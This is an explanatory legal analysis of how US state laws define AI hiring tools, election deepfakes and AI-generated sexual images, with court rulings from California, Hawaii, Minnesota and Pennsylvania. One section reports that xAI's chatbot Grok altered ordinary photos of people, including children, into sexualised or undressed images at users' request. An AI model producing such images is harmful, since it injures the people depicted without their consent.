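California's privacy regulator wrote a test that ignores weights. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Under the definition that Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes, they cover computational tools that handle personal data and either "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. To "substantially replace" it means to use the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a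 reviewer to do all of the following:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, and any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Our recruiter reads the score, interviews the applicant and marks a work sample, so the tool probably falls outside the rules. It would still fall outside them if the score counted for 90% of the decision, as long as the recruiter could interpret the score, considered the interview and work sample, and was free to disagree with the score.

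The employer could still fail to meet these conditions. If the vendor never explained what a score of 62 means, the recruiter may not know how to interpret it, and the condition about interpretation isn't met. If company policy is to hire whoever has the highest total, the recruiter may lack the authority to change the decision, even though the recruiter's own marks make up 60% of that total. It's unclear whether choosing the marks counts as making the decision. The employer can avoid this problem by letting the recruiter choose a candidate who doesn't have the highest total.

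The definition also leaves open how carefully the reviewer has to look. CDF Labor Law (2025), an employment law firm, expects that regulators or courts may have to clarify how much human involvement is enough. Colorado's adopted rules are more demanding because they take into account whether the reviewer had enough time, which California's three conditions do not mention.

The two states' tests otherwise have a lot in common. Under Colorado's Standard 2, it also matters whether the decision-maker understood the subject, had authority and reviewed other information. In California, those facts keep the tool outside the definition, while in Colorado an employer may use them as evidence against a presumption. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, points out that the Colorado statute's definition of "materially influence" does not address the role of a human. The two regimes are likely to give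 different answers about a tool like this one, although DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls them "similar in operation", which is fair for many of the duties.

#### How the California definition shrank

Earlier drafts were much broader. In November 2024 the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency moved forward with one that also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* noted that even spreadsheets could qualify. "Substantially facilitates" is also vague, but it would probably have covered a score worth 40% of a hiring decision.

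In February 2025 CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was turning a limited privacy statute into broad regulation of AI and inventing opt-out rights absent from the statute. It asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions "made without human involvement". Other commenters warned that the definition could cover calculators, databases and tools that merely assist people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to be cautious.

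The agency narrowed the definition to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The board approved the final rules in July 2025, and IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that they were largely unchanged from the May version. The final definition uses nearly the same words as CalChamber's request. Many groups asked for something similar, so this doesn't prove that the agency took the wording from CalChamber, but business groups got most of what they wanted on this point.

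Some commenters still thought the revised definition was too broad, but the California Privacy Protection Agency disagreed. The agency had also removed references to artificial intelligence from the rules, and one commenter feared that companies would now claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that meets it, including AI. That seems right, since the definition depends on what the technology does with personal data, not on what it is called.

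California also has separate rules that cover our scorer however much weight the employer gives its score. The state's Civil Rights Council applied existing employment discrimination law to automated systems from 1 October 2025. Its rules, as quoted by Seyfarth, define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. The state's privacy regulator dropped the idea of facilitating a human decision from its own rules. An employer in Los Angeles could therefore be right that its scorer is not automated decision-making technology under the privacy rules, and still be liable under the civil-rights rules if the scorer discriminates.

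### Illinois: a duty without a threshold

House Bill 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act. It bars employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring and other employment decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. It also requires employers to give notice when they use AI for such decisions.

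The statute defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations (quoted in Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*). Our scorer does this. The weight given to the score doesn't affect whether the law applies, although a lower weight could reduce any discriminatory effect and so make a violation less likely.

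Lawmakers left many details of the notice duty to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Your AI in HR Must-Do List*, the department must write rules on which circumstances require notice, when employers must give it, and how. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* adds that the statute does not specify the notice's content or form. An employer that uses a résumé scorer therefore knows that it almost certainly has to give notice, but not what the notice must say or when to give it.

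The department has made several attempts to fill the gap:

- **December 2025.** A draft surfaced that would require notice whenever an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" a covered decision, as described in Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025). This is about as broad as a reliance test can be. Merely facilitating a decision would be enough.
- **15 May 2026.** The department formally proposed rules, more than four months after the law took effect. Notices would have to explain how the employer uses the technology and what kinds of data it considers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).
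- **June 2026.** The department temporarily withdrew the proposal and cancelled a hearing planned for 10 June, as Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reported on 8 June. The statute stayed in force.

Any new version would also need approval from a joint committee of the legislature, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026).

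New York City employers also spent months under a law whose details were missing, but the city did not enforce it during that time. Illinois employers are more exposed. *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, from the human resources association SHRM, explains that people can enforce the Human Rights Act by filing a charge or suing in state court. A rejected applicant could still do so even if an agency held off on enforcement.

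### What an employer can change

An employer that dislikes these results can redesign its hiring process. Each change below starts from the original 40/35/25 weights.

| Change | New York City | Colorado (2026 rules) | California privacy rules | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the score's weight to 33% | Law no longer applies | Helps a little | No effect | No effect |
| Train the recruiter and allow departures from the total | No effect while the score outweighs the rest | Helps, if the employer keeps records | Makes it much clearer that the rules do not apply | No effect |
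| Record the recruiter's judgment before showing the score | No effect | Probably helps | Little effect | No effect |
| Replace the model with a checklist whose points a manager chose | Law no longer applies | Little effect | Little effect | Law probably no longer applies |

Changing the weights is the easiest option, since the employer edits only one line of a spreadsheet, and it matters most in New York City. It is also the least useful to applicants, because the scorer's output can still determine the result in close cases, as it did for Ana and Ben, without an audit.

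Adding a capable human reviewer costs more but could improve decisions. It is the obvious strategy for California, and the National Law Review tells organisations that enough human involvement lets them avoid the "burdensome compliance activities" that the rules require. In New York City, the tool would still be covered despite the reviewer if its score has the largest weight. In Colorado, the reviewer's work counts only if the employer can show it, and Staney, who advises recruiters, says few teams could do so today.

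The last row is about the technology, not how the employer relies on it. A program that adds up points chosen by a manager does not obviously "infer" anything, so the Illinois definition of AI probably excludes it, and New York City's rule excludes it too. Colorado's definition is wider. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* notes that it requires only personal data and computation, so it covers many tools that employers used long before the recent AI boom. An employer could therefore avoid the Illinois and New York City laws by replacing a model with a cruder checklist, and might make worse decisions as a result.

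Regardless of how the tool works, Colorado's law also excludes decisions about independent contractors and applicants who live outside the state, according to Littler. If the employer used the same scorer to choose a freelancer, Colorado's notice and explanation duties would not apply.

All of this assumes that the recruiter interviews everyone. With 300 applicants and time for 20 interviews, the employer would probably use the score to choose the 20, and most of the differences between the laws would disappear. New York City's law would cover the other 280 people whatever weights the employer uses later, and Colorado's almost certainly would too. California's privacy rules would also apply, because nobody would have reviewed those 280 applications and the employer would therefore have rejected them without human involvement. Illinois's law would still apply.

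Even if all three laws cover the tool, the employer's duties differ. New York City requires a bias audit. Colorado requires the employer to explain each rejection and, if the applicant asks, to complete a human review within 45 days. According to Staney, that review must be done without help from AI. California requires a notice before the employer uses the tool, but Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception that may spare the employer from offering an opt-out or a human appeal. The exception covers a tool used solely to assess whether someone can do the job, provided that it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that had tested the tool for bias, as New York City requires, would have a much stronger claim to the exception.

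## How have courts treated the wording of election deepfake laws?

Federal judges have ruled against two California laws and one Hawaii law on election deepfakes (realistic media, made or altered by software, that show something that did not happen). A similar Minnesota law was still enforceable in February 2026, mostly because its challengers had run into procedural problems. Judges are less tolerant of unclear wording in these laws than in a law on hiring software, because these laws restrict speech.

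### One video and two California laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then running for president. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", and the video's title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk shared the video the same day, and his post drew over 100 million views. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills. Kohls sued that day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

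Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839) applied to anyone who distributed deceptive election deepfakes. Assembly Bill 2655 applied to online platforms with at least a million California users and required them to remove or label such content after someone reported it. Hawaii's Act 191, also from 2024, resembled AB 2839 but added criminal penalties.

| | When content is deceptive | What it must threaten | Satire and parody |
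|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 | It would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" | It is "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate" | Allowed only with a label |
| AB 2655 | Same test | Same harm to a candidate | Exempt, but the law defines neither word |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | A "reasonable viewer or listener" would believe it | A risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters" | No exemption |

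The California laws also covered content about election officials and elected officials that was likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in a result.

All three laws defined "materially deceptive" content by whether a reasonable person would take it for real. Courts have used similar tests for generations, so the term is less vague than it sounds, though a minority of videos will be hard to classify.

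The phrase "electoral prospects" is much more ambiguous. Suppose a fake video puts off 1,000 voters and attracts 1,200 others. The candidate loses some votes but gains more, so it is unclear whether the video did harm. The California laws required the harm to be "reasonably likely", but they did not specify how much harm was enough.

Other terms were clear but broad. Hawaii's law applied to content conveyed "by any means", and the state's lawyer conceded that this included a private message seen by one person. The law also covered media that risked changing how people vote, and nearly every political advertisement is meant to do that.

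### AB 2655 and the platforms

Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 because federal law overrides it, not because of its wording. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. He ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 preempts, or displaces, AB 2655. He said that no part of the state law could survive, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

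The written judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), followed on 20 August. In it, Mendez barred the state from enforcing the law against Musk's company X Corp. and the video site Rumble, but did not decide their free-speech claims. Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert had also challenged the law. Mendez did not decide their claims either, because the state promised them that it would not enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers.

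Legislators had anticipated the Section 230 problem. The bill as introduced in February 2024 included a provision preserving Section 230 rights, which they deleted a month later. A state Senate committee then predicted a challenge under Section 230. *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) cites the legislature's own documents for both details. The brief is by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that opposes the law and represents Rumble, the Bee and Rickert.

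The same brief describes how hard the law would have been to follow. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand. They would have had 72 hours after a report to work out whether, for example, a candidate for a town council had really said something. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 cycle. Most of this is a problem of proof, but the law also had drafting problems. It did not define "elected official", so platforms could not tell whether the term included officials outside California. It also exempted satire without defining it, which left each platform to decide what counted as satire.

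People also seem to have misunderstood the law. Rickert said she did not repost the Harris video because of AB 2655, although it put duties on platforms and none on her. As a plaintiff challenging the law, she had a reason to stress its effects, but she may also have expected a platform to remove or label her post.

California appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The plaintiffs answered on 11 March. Alliance Defending Freedom's brief lists only issues about AB 2655: whether Section 230 preempts it, whether it violates free speech, and whether it is overbroad and vague. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, lists no later step. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez about Section 230, it can end the case without interpreting the disputed wording.

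### AB 2839 and the vagueness ruling

Mendez had blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 with a preliminary injunction based on free speech. He wrote that he did not need to decide Kohls's claim that the law was void for vagueness. He still criticized the wording, calling a candidate's electoral prospects "amorphous" and writing that parts of the law lacked "any objective metric". He suggested that AI-generated estimates of voter turnout might count as false content that undermines confidence in an election result. California did not appeal.

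On 29 August 2025, the judge issued his final decision in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. This time he also held that AB 2839 was unconstitutionally vague on its face. But he had already found that the law violated free speech, so he would have struck it down even if every term had been precise.

Mendez found that AB 2839 restricted speech based on its content, because it applied to particular topics (candidates, officials and voting). He also found that it favoured a viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one, and that it gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than other speakers. Laws like this must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California had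 a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that it had not shown why fact-checking, public education and existing defamation and privacy laws were not enough.

Mendez held that the law's harm tests were "too subjective and vague" because they depend on value judgments. His example was a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's base and alienate everyone else. Part of his objection is that a video's effect is hard to predict, which does not by itself make a test unclear. The other part is that the law did not specify which effect counted when voters react in opposite ways, which is a real gap in the text.

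The other argument was more damaging to the state. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position. The state had first argued that a voter could have taken the video for real, and later that the plaintiffs' satire did not purport to be authentic and so fell outside the law. If the state cannot say whether its law covers the video that prompted it, it will struggle to convince a judge that ordinary people can tell what the law covers.

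The definition may have been clearer than the state's lawyers made it look. A reasonable person would probably not believe that Harris had recorded an advertisement calling herself a diversity hire, so the definition probably did not cover the video. Mendez read it more broadly, reasoning that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for real and that content only had to appear authentic "in some respect". That reading gives little weight to the words "to a reasonable person", because the fact that some people were fooled does not show that a reasonable person would be.

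Mendez's order bars the Attorney General, the Secretary of State and people acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs". But the law also lets anyone who receives a covered deepfake sue for damages. In principle, a recipient could still sue a satirist who was not a plaintiff, though the satirist would have a strong precedent to cite.

### The parody label

AB 2839 allowed satire and parody only with a notice that the media had been manipulated for that purpose. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the legislature had replaced an outright exemption with this requirement. In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest other text shown.

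The size rule was easy to apply, but it could require a very large notice. The notice was a full sentence, and its text had to be as large as the largest caption in the video. Kohls said the notice would fill the whole frame of his video. Mendez compared this with a case in which the Ninth Circuit had rejected a health warning that took up 20% of an advertisement.

In 2024 he wrote that labelling requirements "could pass constitutional muster" if they were narrow enough, and he left one in force. It required audio-only content to carry a spoken notice at the beginning and end and every two minutes in between.

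By August 2025 Mendez had become much more sceptical. California offered to drop the font rule to save the rest, but he refused. He reasoned that a label required only for satire would leave more harmful fakes unlabelled, including those meant to deceive. He also struck down the audio rule because it applied only to candidates portraying themselves. More broadly, he objected that forcing a comedian to announce the joke would "kill the joke" whatever the size of the letters, so a smaller label, which would have met his 2024 objection, would no longer have been enough.

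A label still has some merit. Kohls had put the word "parody" in the title, which may not stay with a clip when people copy it, but a small mark inside the video would. However, a state would have to require the mark for all deceptive election media and defend that requirement under strict scrutiny because it compels speech.

### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's law applied from February of every even-numbered year until the general election. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, but distributing a fake with intent to cause violence was a felony. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, sued in June 2025. On 30 January 2026, three days before the law was due to resume for the election year, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) permanently barred the state's officials from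 enforcing it.

Hawaii argued that its law, Act 191, did not cover satire because no reasonable viewer would believe it. To sue, the satirists had to show that the law arguably covered them, so they stressed how often people believed their jokes. Snopes had consulted 15 sources on the Babylon Bee's headline "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before deciding that it had no basis in fact. The judge sided with the satirists, noting that Act 191 had no exception for satire. At that stage the satirists only needed a plausible reading of the law, so the judge's conclusion doesn't settle how a Hawaii court would apply the reasonable-viewer test to a joke.

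Clear wording also hurt the state. Act 191 covered only an "advertisement", which it defined as any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot issue and supports or opposes it. Hawaii asked the judge to limit this to explicit appeals to vote one way. The judge refused because the definition was unambiguous, and the Ninth Circuit had already found it precise enough in an earlier case. Judges have much less room to narrow a plain, broad term than a vague one.

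The judge also found the law vague because it punished people who acted "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's prospects or changing votes. Speakers had to assess that risk themselves, and enforcers could apply their own biases. O'Brien planned to post an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, a Democrat. The image would probably cost Green votes among Democrats but might win him some among Republicans. Recklessness is a familiar legal idea, and I would not expect it to make a law vague if the risk were concrete, such as injury. The problem came from applying it to something as uncertain as a change in votes.

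### Minnesota's law survives for now

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share AI-generated deepfakes intended to influence an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged it in September 2024 by suing the state's Attorney General, Keith Ellison (*Kohls v. Ellison*). The district court refused their request for a preliminary injunction, and the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, upheld the refusal on 9 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before requesting the injunction, which undercut any claim of urgency. The court ruled on timing and left the constitutional questions open.

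X Corp. brought its own case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in 2025. Judge Laura Provinzino paused its constitutional claims until the *Kohls* appeal ended but let it argue that Section 230 preempts the law, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she rejected the Section 230 challenge because X had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw explains that the law penalizes users who spread deepfakes, and that Provinzino thought X itself was unlikely to act with the required recklessness.

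None of these rulings decided what the wording of Minnesota's law means, so the law's survival is weak evidence that it is better drafted than California's. However, the Eighth Circuit's decision removed the reason for delaying X's constitutional claims.

### The best case for the states

California and Hawaii each convinced a judge that deepfakes threaten elections. California's legislature cited robocalls made before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's urged people not to vote. A law that could never cover such calls would have an important gap.

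The states could also point to limits in their laws. AB 2839 required a person to act knowingly and "with malice", and AB 2655 required platforms to know that content was covered or to recklessly disregard that fact. These requirements protect people who share a fake by mistake, but they do little for satirists, who know their content is false, or for campaigners, who generally want to hurt their opponents' chances. O'Brien openly accepted that her posts might persuade people to vote against Green.

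The restricted periods were long. AB 2839 applied for 120 days before any California election. For content that did not depict a candidate, it also applied for 60 days afterwards. A year with a June primary and a November general election would have about 240 restricted days for candidate deepfakes, not counting special elections. Hawaii's period lasted about nine months.

A much shorter period might have helped the states with their hardest problem, explaining why more speech was not a sufficient answer to fakes. In his 2024 order, Mendez quoted a 1927 Supreme Court opinion in which the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time". There is no time to answer a fake released the night before a vote, but there is time to answer one released months earlier.

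Hawaii's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation spreads in the same way, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii acknowledged the disagreement but found that targeted counter-speech appeared viable. The state had the burden of proof, and its own expert had agreed that better media literacy helps people spot fakes, but said it costs more than a ban.

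#### A narrower law

Hawaii already had a much narrower law, which the plaintiffs cited as an alternative and did not challenge. It forbids knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or "about the time, date, place, or means of voting". Applying it requires checking facts, such as when polls close, rather than predicting how voters will react. It covers leaflets as well as cloned voices because it applies regardless of how someone made the message.

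Mendez suggested a similar limit for California. He also suggested covering only false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or letting only harmed candidates sue. Such laws would be easier to defend but would leave out many deepfakes. For example, a cloned Biden voice telling people to stay at home does not necessarily give a false date or place for voting. It may still count as voter interference, but the state would have to prove that it kept people from voting.

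### What better drafting could have fixed

The judges' main objection was that these laws restricted political speech because of its content, though clearer wording would have answered some of the other objections.

| Objection | Would a redraft answer it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what harms "electoral prospects" | Yes, by requiring proof of a specific harm or dropping the phrase |
| The parody label fills the screen | Yes, with a smaller label |
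| A label for satire alone misses worse fakes | Yes, by labelling all deceptive media, though this compels more speech |
| Almost anyone who sees a fake can sue | Yes, by letting only the person harmed sue |
| The law covers fakes that hurt a candidate and ignores those that help | Only partly |
| The law singles out speech about candidates and elections | No |
| Section 230 protects platforms | No, unless the duty falls on someone else |

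The Hawaii ruling explains the fifth row. The state's law covered any fake that might change votes in either direction, and the judge agreed that it did not favour a viewpoint on its face. But the judge expected uneven enforcement because candidates will not sue over fakes that help them. The broader wording also covered more protected speech.

Suppose a state banned, for the 30 days before an election, any AI-made video that shows a candidate saying something they never said. Almost everyone would understand the ban, but a judge would still ask why it applies to candidates and not to film stars, and why it covers harmless jokes as well as fraud. The state would then have to prove that no less restrictive law would work, which neither California nor Hawaii did.

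## When does an AI-made sexual image fall under state law?

States can restrict sexual deepfakes more freely than election deepfakes, because the Constitution does not protect obscenity or child pornography. Legislators wrote the older statutes for photographs of real people, and prosecutors could not tell whether the wording covered AI images. California, Pennsylvania and other states have since amended their laws, but the new laws still differ on which images they cover.

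### What the older laws assumed

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on promoting sexual performances by children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show minors. As News From The States explains, the Court left in place a provision on "computer morphing", which means altering a picture of a real child to make it sexual. The Court reasoned that such images "implicate the interests of real children". Legislators could therefore ban a fake nude of a real classmate fairly safely, but an image of a child who does not exist was much harder to ban unless it was obscene.

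Laws on sexual images of adults had a different problem. Minnesota's law against sharing private sexual images covers an image only if the person who obtained or created it should have known that the subject expected privacy. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt quotes this condition from the 2020 state Supreme Court ruling that upheld the law. The condition suits a private photo that a former partner posts online, but it is a poor fit for a fake nude made from a public Instagram photo, because the subject had no expectation of privacy in the original.

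### Eight cases in Ventura County

Erik Nasarenko, district attorney of Ventura County, California, said his office had received eight cases in eight months "that we wanted to prosecute but could not", according to Audacy's *AI-generated child porn legal in CA*. He told KCLU, in *New legislation signed into California law to protect children from abuse* (2024), that his staff first thought some of the images showed real people, then learned that AI had produced them. KEYT reports that the office could not prosecute one case because the video did not depict actual people, and that it also did not prosecute a man who admitted using his computer to create and share the material, some of it made to order.

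California responded with Assembly Bill 1831 (AB 1831) and a companion bill, which extended the state's child pornography laws to images digitally altered or generated with AI. According to a California Senate committee analysis, the Assembly passed AB 1831 by 71 votes to 0, and the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch opposed it unless amended. The Assembly's own analysis described the bill as an attempt to "thread a needle" between deepfakes and the First Amendment.

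Nasarenko co-sponsored the bill, so he had a reason to stress the gap. His office never charged the eight cases, so no court tested his reading of the old wording in them. He may also have had weaker charges available, since KEYT calls the made-to-order material obscene. Whether a judge would have agreed with him hardly matters for these cases, because a prosecutor who believes a statute requires a real child will not file charges when no real child is involved.

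### The Lancaster school case

Two 14-year-old boys in Pennsylvania combined photos of girls, many from Instagram, with virtual images of adults, according to WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes* (2026). Some of the girls were their classmates at Lancaster Country Day School. State Senator Tracy Pennycuick told PublicSource that legislators were hearing from the district attorney that "it wasn't illegal", because the law predated AI. But she told FOX43 it was a "grey area" because the old law did not specifically list AI. The legislature then passed Act 125 of 2024, which classifies explicit AI-generated images of minors as child sexual abuse material.

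The old wording may have worked better than Pennycuick thought. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the boys admitted to 59 counts of sexual abuse of children and received probation in March 2026. Parents had gone to the police in May 2024, before the new act. A state cannot apply a new criminal law to earlier conduct, so any charges over images that existed by then must have rested on the old text. That text apparently covered altered photos of real girls, but the boys did not contest the question, so no judge had to decide it.

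The wording of the law protected the school, whose officials received a tip about the images in November 2023 and never told the police. District Attorney Heather Adams said the officials were not required "under the letter of the law" to report the tip to the state's child abuse hotline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and she did not charge the school.

A more recent Pennsylvania case, in the Radnor school district, involved an image that was harder to classify. A student used an app that makes people in photos appear to move and dance. In January 2026 the district told parents that no evidence showed "anything inappropriate". A week later the police announced a harassment charge after investigating possible "non-consensual sexualized imagery" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nobody has explained the discrepancy, but one possibility is that a dance can be sexual without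 being explicit. If so, an amendment about explicit images would not help.

### Comparing the definitions

The last column of this table uses a test case in which someone has AI turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic image of them in a bikini, without their consent.

| Law | Who the image shows | What it must show | What the law forbids | Does it cover the bikini image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
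| Minnesota, private sexual images | Someone who could expect privacy | A private sexual image | Sharing | No |
| California, AB 1831 | A minor | Sexual conduct | Making and sharing | Probably not, even for a child |
| Pennsylvania, Act 125 | A minor | Explicit content | Making and sharing | Probably not, even for a child |
| Minnesota, 2026 "nudification" ban | Any identifiable person | A realistic "intimate part" that the original did not show | Providing the tool | Yes, as the state reads it |
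| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | Any identifiable person | Nudity or sexual conduct | Publishing | No |

Whether a law covers making an image or only sharing it matters a great deal to victims. Jessica Guistolise told Minnesota legislators that a friend of over 20 years had used a photo from her private Facebook account to create pornographic images of her, and had done the same to more than 80 other women. A law that covers only sharing does not apply until somebody shares an image, and the victim then has to find it.

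### The Grok images

At the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were asking it to undress people in ordinary photos or put them in bikinis. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to the company on 23 January. The Illinois Attorney General's Office cited an analysis that found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive" images an hour over one day (*Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). The D.C. Attorney General's Office said Grok had also altered pictures of children to show them "in minimal clothing and sexual situations" (*Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*).

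These phrases describe the harm well but don't match the definitions in most laws. An image of a child in a sexual situation may well fall under a child pornography statute. An image of an adult in a bikini is at most "sexually suggestive", so it was probably outside almost every law then in force. The attorneys general also urged xAI to honour requests to remove images, which federal law did not yet require.

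California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease and desist letter over Grok's explicit deepfakes. According to CalMatters (2026), he relied on the state's public decency laws and on a deepfake pornography law that was two weeks old. His letter complained of "suggestive and sexually explicit scenarios", but his main demand, as quoted in Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*, concerned "digitized sexually explicit material". His legal claim is much stronger for the explicit images than for the suggestive ones.

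Existing laws did reach some users. xAI's complaint, as quoted by Minnesota, gives 2026 figures of 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing children and 244 arrests.

### Minnesota bans the tool

Minnesota is the only state in this comparison whose law would probably cover the bikini images. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" a picture. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the identifiable individual. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each use, and victims can sue.

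The reach of Minnesota's ban on AI nudification depends on which existing definition of "intimate part" it uses. The Senate's version, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), originally used the one in the state's sexual deepfake statute, which is limited to genitals and similar areas and women's nipples. The enacted law instead uses the definition for sexual assault offences. That definition is broad because it concerns touching, and it includes the inner thigh, as the law professor Jeff Kosseff pointed out in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A picture that shows someone's inner thigh may just be a picture of them in shorts.

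The state accepts much of this breadth. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the ban does not cover a swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo, only a fully clothed person whom AI depicts in one. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the subject's choice, and the law has no exception for consent. Read literally, the law would penalise a shop whose website lets customers upload a photo and see themselves in a swimsuit.

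Other parts of the definition are unclear as well:

- **The original.** If a user types a celebrity's name and uploads nothing, there is no obvious "original" to compare with the result.
- **Skill.** The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", defined as a "substantial application" of individual skill and judgment. A user who refines a prompt forty times may or may not qualify.
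- **Parody.** xAI's example was an image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state answered that people could still make it in a program like Photoshop, and also that the realism test exempts all parody. If the second answer were right, the first would be unnecessary. A realistic picture can also convince people that the chest is the politician's even if they see that the scene is a joke.

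The definition of "identifiable" is clearer, and very broad. A person is identifiable if they can recognise themselves in the image, so cropping out their face would not necessarily make them unidentifiable.

xAI sued on 27 July. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in September because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. No court has therefore interpreted the disputed terms. The state has asked the federal court to send any doubt about "intimate part" to the Minnesota Supreme Court, which could narrow the phrase in a way that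 a federal judge cannot.

Masnick thinks the drafting is the main problem. The state's older law survived because it defined the images precisely, required intent and lack of consent, and had seven exemptions. The new law requires neither intent nor lack of consent, and its only exemption is for skill. In the passages Masnick quotes from the 2020 ruling, the court refused to create a new unprotected category and upheld the older law because it was narrow. The Attorney General's brief nevertheless cites the ruling as if it had denied such images constitutional protection.

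The state's best argument is that a company can switch off a feature, while laws against individual users often can't be enforced because more than half of victims don't know who made the images. That justifies regulating the tool, but it doesn't explain why the definition has to cover thighs or consenting adults. Kosseff thinks xAI has strong arguments, though he expects Minnesota to be in a better position than California was with its election law.

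### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

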